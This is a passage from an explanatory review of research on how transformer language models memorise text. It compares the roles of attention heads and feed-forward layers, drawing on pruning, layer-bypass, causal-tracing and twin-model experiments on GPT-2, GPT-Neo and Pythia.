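*The Head Complexity of Boolean Functions in Single-Layer Attention* (2026) proves that an attention-only layer, even with trained heads, needs exactly m heads to compute the parity of m bits. Wider vectors or greater numerical precision can't make up for a missing head. The paper also proves a result closer to memorisation. For almost all ways of labelling every n-bit string yes or no, the layer needs at least on the order of $2^n/n^2$ heads to reproduce the labels. Ignoring the constant factor, that is about 2,600 heads for the roughly one million 20-bit strings.

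### A hundred thousand random sequences

Nguyen, Norman and Reddy separated the layers differently in *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers*. They trained models on one set of random sequences and then on another, then combined parts of the models saved at different times.

Each set contains 100,000 sequences of 100 random bits, and the model predicts each bit from those before it. The k-th most common sequence appears with frequency proportional to 1/k. In a full training run of a one-layer model, the most common sequence appears about 1.7 million times and the rarest about 17. Nguyen and colleagues count a sequence as memorised once the model predicts 90% of its bits correctly. This is close to the maximum for a rare sequence, because the model has to guess until it has seen about 17 bits, the number needed to tell 100,000 sequences apart.

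They used 12-layer models similar to GPT-2 and models with a single attention layer followed by a three-layer feed-forward block. In both, the number of memorised sequences rose in proportion to the number of parameters. The 12-layer models stored about 1 bit per parameter and the models with one attention layer about 0.5, while Dong and colleagues' standard model stored almost 3. The difference is hard to interpret, because the rarer sequences appeared so few times and the loss was still falling slowly when training ended.

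### Joining new attention to an old feed-forward block

For the swap, Nguyen and colleagues trained one-layer models for 40,000 steps on one set of sequences, then for another 40,000 on a new set. By the end, the models predicted the new sequences well and had forgotten the old ones. The researchers then combined the final attention weights with the feed-forward block saved just before the dataset changed, and tested this hybrid on the old sequences without further training.

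The hybrid predicted the old sequences better than chance, which is 50% for random bits, so putting back the old feed-forward block restored some of the lost memories. Nguyen and colleagues show the hybrid's accuracy only in a graph, without an exact figure. They don't report the reverse swap, which would combine the old attention with the new feed-forward block.

Both omissions matter. A hybrid that recovered nearly all the old accuracy would suggest that the feed-forward block held almost all of the memorised information. If it recovered only a little, the old attention weights could have held the rest, or the old feed-forward block might still hold the memories but no longer respond correctly to the new attention's output. Above-chance recall in the reverse swap would be evidence that attention had also stored some of the old sequences.

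Hazy Research's *MLPs are Hebbian Memories* (2026) shows that a constructed feed-forward memory can still work when those signals change somewhat. If trained feed-forward blocks behave similarly, the hybrid would recall the sequences whose signals had changed least. The result also fits Zucchet and colleagues' finding that forgetting came mainly from changes in the feed-forward layers.

### How attention identifies a sequence

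Linear classifiers identified a sequence less than half the time from the feed-forward output of Nguyen and colleagues' one-layer models. Their accuracy using the attention output passed 80% early in training and kept rising. The classifiers used outputs from 25 positions in each of 1,000 sequences that were not in the models' training data.

Guessing would give only 0.1%, so the feed-forward outputs still contained a good deal of information about the text. Neither layer could have memorised the sequences, because they were new. The test therefore measures how well a layer distinguishes texts, and is not direct evidence of where memories are stored.

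The attention patterns show how the heads distinguish sequences. Each head mostly attends to its own fixed set of positions, and keeps attending to them as the sequence grows. The feed-forward block therefore receives similar information at every step and can recognise the sequence in the same way each time. The patterns remain useful when the dataset changes because they specify only which positions to attend to and contain nothing about a particular sequence.

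When Nguyen and colleagues set the attention weights to zero throughout training, the models failed to learn the sequences. We would expect this even if the feed-forward block stored everything. Without attention, the block receives only the current bit and its position, and about half of all the sequences have the same bit at that position. Even a plain average of the earlier tokens would add little more than the number of ones so far. The failure therefore shows that attention is necessary for memorising whole sequences, but not which weights store them.

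### Memorising faster with practice

After the change of dataset, accuracy dropped to chance but then rose much faster than at the start of training. The largest one-layer model, with 57 million parameters, memorised some of the new sequences after training on them once. Nguyen and colleagues call this effect meta-memorisation, in which memorising one set of random sequences makes a model quicker to memorise another.

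They also found the effect within a single dataset. Let $n_k$ be the number of times a model sees the k-th most common sequence before memorising it. This number falls as sequences get rarer:

$$n_k \propto k^{-\alpha}, \qquad \alpha \approx 0.7 \text{ (12 layers)}, \qquad \alpha \approx 0.85 \text{ (one layer)}$$

So a sequence ten times rarer needs only about a fifth as many presentations in the 12-layer models, and a seventh as many in the one-layer models. Models memorise the rarer sequences later in training, so they must be storing more from each presentation by then.

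To estimate how fast this improves, suppose that the amount stored per presentation grows with training time t as $t^\beta$. Sequence k appears at a rate proportional to 1/k, so the model memorises it at a time $\tau_k$ proportional to $k\,n_k$, or $k^{1-\alpha}$. By then the model has stored an amount proportional to $\tau_k^{\beta+1}/k$. Every sequence has 100 bits, so this amount must be the same for all k:

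$$\frac{\tau_k^{\,\beta+1}}{k} \;\propto\; k^{(1-\alpha)(\beta+1)-1} = \text{constant} \quad\Rightarrow\quad \beta = \frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}$$

This gives β ≈ 2.3 for the 12-layer models. Doubling the training time would then make each presentation about five times as effective. For the one-layer models β is about 5.7, but this estimate is unreliable because a small error in α changes β a lot when α is close to 1. Larger models followed the same curve for longer before the improvement stopped.

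To find out whether attention was responsible, Nguyen and colleagues copied the one-layer models every 50 training steps. They froze each copy's attention weights and trained only the feed-forward block on new sequences, for up to 1,000 steps. Copies from later in training learned the new sequences better, especially in large models. Copies also learned better when a linear classifier could more easily identify sequences from their attention outputs.

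So attention that has learned to distinguish sequences seems to help the feed-forward block store new ones. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that attention only limits memorisation. Slow learning of attention patterns may hold memorisation back at first, but once the model has learned them, they speed up further memorisation.

However, the later copies also started with a feed-forward block that had been trained for longer, which could explain some of the improvement. Joining trained attention to an untrained feed-forward block would separate the two effects. Zucchet and colleagues did something close to this when they trained a new model with the attention patterns of an old one, and the new model no longer stalled in learning facts.

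Nguyen and colleagues also reproduced the effect in a simplified mathematical model. It stores the most recent sequences in a list, and its "heads" compress each sequence into a few numbers used to look it up. In one version, they froze the heads after changing the dataset, and accuracy on the new sequences soon roughly matched accuracy on the old ones. The model stores its memories outside attention by design, so the result shows that this separation can produce faster memorising, but it is not evidence that transformers work the same way.

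### A large feed-forward block and patternless data

The design of the one-layer models favours storage in the feed-forward block. This block has three layers, whereas an ordinary feed-forward layer has two weight matrices, and it comes after the only attention layer. Nguyen and colleagues did not report a swap in the 12-layer models, where attention and feed-forward layers alternate and later heads can use what earlier feed-forward layers have retrieved.

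In the one-layer models, performance was much worse when the feed-forward block was narrower than the model's vectors, but making the block wider than the vectors helped only a little. If the block has three weight matrices and the same width $d$ as the vectors, it has about $3d^2$ weights, compared with $4d^2$ in attention. The best use of a fixed number of parameters therefore put at least as many into attention as into the feed-forward block, even though the swap suggests that the feed-forward block holds many of the memories.

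Experiments on random bits also miss much of how a model memorises text. *For Better or for Worse, Transformers Seek Patterns for Memorization* (Panwar, Weiss and colleagues, 2025) suggests that recognising patterns drives memorisation in language models, much as it drives generalisation. A model can reconstruct part of a memorised sentence from grammar and common phrases, and attention may contribute more to that than to recalling random bits. Nguyen and colleagues name the lack of structure in their sequences as a limitation, and propose repeating the experiments on data with controlled amounts of structure.

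## Removing attention from language models that recite training text

Language models trained on real text can recite long passages of it, such as legal notices and newsletter sign-up forms. In a 2026 experiment, Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro found that removing attention heads that look redundant on a benchmark stops most of this recitation. This weakens the 2019 studies as evidence that attention memorises little. It is harder to tell whether these heads store the text or only help to retrieve it.

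### Closing gates on heads in GPT-2-XL and Pythia

In *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories*, Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro put a gate on each head, as Voita and colleagues had done, but kept all the model's weights frozen. Each gate is 1 if a learned number $a_h$ is positive and 0 otherwise. A step like this has no useful slope, so the training algorithm pretends that the gate is the smooth function $\sigma(a_h)$ when it calculates gradients. The loss is

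$$L = \max\big(0,\; L_{\text{gated}} - L_{\text{original}} - \ln r\big) + \lambda \sum_h \sigma(a_h)$$

where r is the largest acceptable ratio between the gated model's perplexity and the original's. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro set r to 1, so the first term is zero whenever the gated model predicts a batch of text at least as well as the full model. The second term pushes gates towards closing. After 1,000 steps, they kept the gate settings with the lowest perplexity ratio on any batch.

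They trained the gates on one part of WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and measured perplexity on another. To test recitation, they gave the model the first 32 tokens of a training passage and generated the most probable token at each step. A passage counted as recited if the next 32 tokens all matched the passage. They used only passages that the full model could recite.

| Model | Heads kept | How they chose the heads | WikiText perplexity | Passages recited |
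|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-XL | 1,200 of 1,200 | none removed | 10.08 | 5,540 |
| GPT-2-XL | 471 | trained gates | 9.16 | 473 |
| GPT-2-XL | 471 | at random | 146.82 | 330 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 1,024 of 1,024 | none removed | 7.56 | 20,000 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 628 | trained gates | 7.32 | 2,875 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 628 | at random | 18.30 | 4,326 |

With the trained gates, GPT-2-XL lost 91.5% of its recitations while its perplexity improved. The random-removal counts for this model are doubtful because the paper gives the same three counts (for prompts of 16, 32 and 50 tokens) in a second experiment that kept 642 heads, so they can't be used to judge how much the choice of heads matters.

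The Pythia-2.8B figures don't have this problem. Removing heads at random more than doubled the model's perplexity, but it reduced recitation about as much as the trained gates did. With 50-token prompts, the model still recited 4,661 and 4,770 passages under the two methods. The choice of heads therefore affected ordinary prediction much more than recitation, which suggests that recitation depends on many heads throughout the model.

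The recitation test is also strict, because one wrong token makes a passage count as lost. A model that got each token right 94% of the time, independently of the others, would get 32 in a row right only about 14% of the time, which is roughly the share of passages that the pruned Pythia-2.8B still recited. The pruned model may therefore remember much more of these passages than the share it recited in full.

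"Redundant" here means redundant for predicting WikiText. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro got different sets of heads when they trained the gates on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage. With those gates, GPT-2-XL kept 642 heads and recited 1,133 passages. They did not test the pruned models on factual questions or long documents. Choosing heads using Wikipedia articles also adapts the model to that kind of text, which may be why perplexity improved.

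The experiment did not remove feed-forward units for comparison. Closing 729 heads in GPT-2-XL disables about 299 million weights. A matching test would use gates trained in the same way to close about 93,000 of the model's 307,000 feed-forward hidden units, which contain the same number of weights. If that stopped as much recitation, the effect would not be specific to attention.

### Sharply focused attention on memorised text

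Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro also counted how often a head gives more than 95% of its attention to a single token. This happened 1.40 times as often on memorised passages as on others in Pythia-2.8B, and 1.76 times as often in GPT-2-XL. Heads that focused this sharply were also more likely to attend to the same token. After pruning, the ratios fell to 1.22 in Pythia-2.8B and 1.32 in GPT-2-XL.

The models also predicted memorised text with very high confidence. In Pythia-2.8B, the top token's score exceeded the second-highest by 8.79 on average, which made the top token about 6,600 times as likely. Pruning cut the gap to 3.60, or about 37 times as likely. On other passages, the gap fell only from 2.01 to 1.86.

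Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro suggest that many heads focusing on the same tokens produce a strong joint signal for the memorised continuation, and that pruning weakens this signal. The proof by Mahdavi and colleagues also uses saturated attention, but it covers only a single attention layer. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro acknowledge that their evidence is correlational. They did not match the two sets of passages for predictability, so sharp attention could occur in predictable text generally. The lead over the runner-up would also shrink once a pruned model strayed from a passage and began to write ordinary text.

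### Bypassing attention in the last quarter of the layers

Menta, Agrawal and Agarwal (2025), in *Analyzing Memorization in Large Language Models through the Lens of Model Attribution*, intervened on whole attention layers in two GPT-Neo models (1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters) and four Pythia models (1.4 to 12 billion). For each family, they collected 15,000 training passages that the models could nearly always recite. The GPT-Neo models had to reproduce the next 50 tokens from a 150-token prompt, and the Pythia models the next 32 from a 32-token prompt.

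Setting a layer's attention output to zero can make a model produce gibberish, so they made every token attend only to itself. The head's output for token i then becomes

$$\text{output}_i = v_i\, W^O$$

The value and output weights still work, but no information moves between tokens in that layer.

Bypassing one layer in the last quarter of the model (layers 18 to 24 in GPT-Neo-1.3B) greatly reduced recitation and barely changed the benchmark scores. Bypassing an early layer stopped recitation almost completely, but it also reduced benchmark accuracy to chance. Scores on PIQA and ARC-Easy, which test everyday physics and school science, fell less than scores on two tests of language understanding.

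Larger models changed less when Menta and colleagues bypassed a single layer. Bypassing a quarter of the layers brought exact recitation close to zero in every model, and benchmark scores fell least when it was the last quarter.

Menta and colleagues explain the difference between early and late layers with a bound on how far the bypass can move a token's vector. For one block, treating the feed-forward layer as roughly linear and leaving out the error of that approximation,

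$$\|\text{change}\| \;\leq\; (1+\|W\|)\, M\, (1-\alpha)$$

Here $\|W\|$ is the most the feed-forward layer can stretch a vector, M is the largest distance between the token's vector and any other, and α is the attention the token already gave itself. If α is 0.9, the limit is a tenth of what it would be if α were 0. In the next block, the change can grow by a factor of up to $(1+\|W\|)(1+\alpha)$. With $\|W\|$ = 0.5 and α = 0.1, that factor is 1.65, and over six blocks the limit would grow about twentyfold.

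A change in an early layer can therefore grow through more blocks. However, these bounds are upper limits, and the actual changes could be much smaller. They also apply equally to memorised and new text, so they don't explain why recitation suffers more than benchmark scores. Part of the reason may be that the recitation test is stricter. An error rate of 1.5% per token would spoil about half of all 50-token continuations, but might hardly affect a multiple-choice score.

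Menta and colleagues conclude that attention in the deeper layers is mainly responsible for memorisation, but they did not intervene on feed-forward layers. Attention in those layers could also matter because it delivers information that earlier layers have looked up, as in Zucchet and colleagues' account of how models recall facts about people.

### Heads near the bottom of the model

Other studies point to the lowest layers. In *Localizing Paragraph Memorization in Language Models*, Stoehr, Gordon and colleagues (2024) studied GPT-Neo 125M, which has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. They collected 442 paragraphs that the model could continue exactly for 50 tokens after a 50-token prompt, and compared the model's gradients on these with those on paragraphs it had not memorised.

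Stoehr and colleagues found that memorisation involved many layers and components. When they looked for changes that would disrupt memorised paragraphs and leave others alone, the value weights of head 2 in layer 1 had the largest gradients. This head attends mostly to rare words, and its attention to a token had a correlation of −0.97 with how common the token is. Voita and colleagues found a similar rare-word head in the first layer of their translation models.

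Rare words were also important for recitation. In one paragraph, replacing the word "email" with a random token shortened the correct continuation by 45 tokens, although the word came about 20 tokens before the continuation began. Stoehr and colleagues suggest that the model may use a paragraph's rare words as a signature to look it up in memory. If so, the head supplies the signature, and the paragraph could be stored elsewhere.

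They base their case for the head on gradients and attention patterns, not on switching it off. Another method they tried, copying activity from one run of the model into another, pointed to different components.

In *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) switched off single attention heads. When they set the weights of one first-layer head in Pythia-1B to zero, the model could still recite only six of 64 memorised passages. Its loss on passages it had not memorised rose by about 0.25, which corresponds to 28% higher perplexity, so the head also helps the model predict other text. They found no such head when they ran the same search on models with 1.4 billion parameters or more.

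Eichin and colleagues also measured which weights learn a passage during training. They took public checkpoints, simulated a training step that included the passage, and split the resulting fall in loss among the model's parts. For a small step, part r lowers the loss by about

$$\nabla_r \ell(x) \cdot u_r(x)$$

where $\nabla_r \ell(x)$ is the gradient of the passage's loss with respect to the weights in that part, and $u_r(x)$ is the amount that training on the passage subtracts from them. The product is large if the gradient and the update are large and point in similar directions. Eichin and colleagues call the similarity in direction self-alignment.

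For memorised passages, the feed-forward layers contributed the most to self-alignment, about twice as much as they did for other passages. Attention also contributed more than it did for other passages. But when the researchers ranked individual weights by influence and zeroed the top ones, most of those weights were in attention layers. Zeroing about 0.002% of the weights outside the embeddings stopped Pythia-1B from reciting the test passages.

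These findings are compatible if feed-forward layers store much of the memorised text and a few attention weights are essential for retrieving it. A single head that affects dozens of unrelated passages looks more like a shared step in retrieval than a store for each passage. This is only an inference, because the method could not measure what a single head learned.

The disagreement over layers may come partly from the choice of test passages. Dentan, Buscaldi and Vanier (2025), in *Guess or Recall?*, point out that 54% of the samples in the Stoehr study were code. Much of a code snippet is predictable from its opening, so a model can complete it without having memorised all of it. They trained small image-recognition networks to tell different kinds of passage apart by their attention patterns in three Pythia models. In Pythia-12B, lower layers, especially layer 6, were the most informative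 for guessable passages. For passages the model had to recall, the final layer was the most informative, and the relevant attention was on the few tokens just before the current one.

This would reconcile Stoehr and colleagues' findings in low layers with Menta and colleagues' findings in high ones. But Eichin and colleagues excluded code and repetitive text and still found a crucial head in the first layer. Model size may also matter, because the single-head effect that Eichin and colleagues found disappeared at about the size of Menta and colleagues' smallest model. Dentan and colleagues did not examine feed-forward layers, and their classifiers show only where attention patterns differ.

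### Locating facts in feed-forward layers

The view that feed-forward layers store a model's knowledge owes much to *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), by Meng, Bau and colleagues. Their method, causal tracing, begins with a prompt such as "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of". They add noise to the vectors for "The Eiffel Tower" so that the model no longer predicts "Paris", then restore the original activity at one layer and one token at a time. If restoring a layer and token brings "Paris" back, that location is important for recalling the fact.

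The most important feed-forward layers were in the middle of the model, at the last token of the subject. Meng and colleagues then changed the weights of one feed-forward layer to insert a new fact. The edits worked best at the same token in the middle layers, and they carried over to other wordings of the prompt.

A follow-up, *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022), examined the language model GPT-J, where early attention at the last subject token also had a strong effect. The researchers repeated the tracing while holding attention at that token in its noisy state, so that attention there could not respond to the restored activity. The results hardly changed, which suggests that this attention does little to mediate recall. Attention at the last token of the prompt was still important, presumably because it retrieves the answer.

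Later work cast doubt on using causal tracing to infer where a model stores facts. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), Hase, Bansal and colleagues reported surprising differences between where causal tracing locates facts and where editing works. A successful edit is therefore weak evidence that the original fact was stored where the edit was made.

One result in the 2022 study suggests that attention can hold verbatim text. When Meng and colleagues edited late attention layers, the model could repeat the new statement but didn't apply it to other wordings. That is a failure when the goal is to edit a fact, but repeating a fixed wording is close to what verbatim recall requires.

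*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) applies a similar method to Qwen models that fall back on memorised answers after reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards correct answers. Copying in feed-forward outputs restored more of the correct answers than copying in attention-head outputs, and the paper concludes that feed-forward layers are the main store. But a feed-forward output depends on what attention has already brought to that token, so copying it in also copies the result of earlier retrieval.

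### Storing a passage or supplying its cue

Suppose a model has memorised the invented sentence "The lighthouse at Skerrow closed in 1931." After "in", the model gives "1931" a score of 8 and its nearest rival, "spring", a score of 3. Masking one head lowers the score of "1931" to 0, so the model writes "spring". The head could have been doing any of three jobs:

- Storing: the head attends to "Skerrow", and its value and output weights turn that token's vector into a score of 8 for "1931".
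- Cueing: the head copies the vector for "Skerrow" to the position of "in". A later feed-forward layer recognises the combination and adds 8 to the score of "1931".
- Carrying: an earlier feed-forward layer has already added "1931" to the vector at "Skerrow", and the head copies it to the position of "in".

Masking the head stops the recitation in all three cases, so two further tests are needed to distinguish them. The first masks the head but holds the outputs of later feed-forward layers at their normal values. The second gives the head the weights it would have had if the model had never seen the sentence. The table shows the resulting score for "1931", which has to exceed 3.

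| Test | Storing | Cueing | Carrying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mask the head | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mask the head, hold later feed-forward outputs | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| Replace the head's weights | 0 | 8 | 8 |

The replacement weights must come from a twin model, trained from the same checkpoint on the same data without the sentence. The test assumes that the twin's head is generally as good at finding or copying rare words. If learning the sentence also changed where the head attends, replacing all its weights could break a cue, which could be mistaken for removing stored text. Replacing only the value and output weights reduces this problem. Self-repair could hide an effect in any of these tests. A real passage may also involve all three jobs at different tokens.

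None of the head-removal experiments on recitation included both further tests. In Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro's results, the pruned GPT-2-XL recited 6% of the passages after a 16-token prompt but 23% after a 50-token one, even though it then had to get 50 tokens right instead of 16. This fits cueing, because a longer prompt contains more cues, which could make up for missing heads. But the two sets of passages differ, and the Pythia models show no such trend.

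In *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, Huang, Yang and Potts (2024) built the twin models these tests need by continuing to train Pythia models from a checkpoint, with and without a few new passages of 256 tokens. The twin that had not seen the passages still predicted about a quarter of the memorised tokens correctly, so part of a recitation is ordinary language modelling. Swapping components between the twins suggested that much of the rest uses general skills both models share.

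In their most relevant experiment, they started from a checkpoint of Pythia-160M and trained only the feed-forward layers, only the attention heads, or the whole model. When a passage appeared once in every 50,000 training examples, neither partly frozen model could memorise it. When it appeared once in every 10,000, the model with frozen attention memorised 40 tokens on average, about 80% as many as the fully trainable model. Attention patterns learned from other text were therefore good enough to retrieve new passages, which the frozen heads could not have stored.

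Huang and colleagues conclude that verbatim recall requires changes to the feed-forward layers but can largely reuse existing attention. The comparison is uneven because feed-forward layers hold 35% of this model's weights and attention holds 17%. Still, attention is unlikely to have lacked the capacity. Ten passages of 256 tokens contain at most about 40,000 bits, and attention's roughly 27 million weights could store over 2,000 times as much at the 3.6 bits per parameter that Morris and colleagues measured. Attention more likely learned the passages too slowly in the training available.

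The experiment shows that a model doesn't need to store new passages in attention, but it may still store some of them there when all its weights can train. The experiment also starts from a model whose attention has already adapted to feed-forward layers, unlike the attention-only models that Ndubuaku and colleagues trained from scratch.
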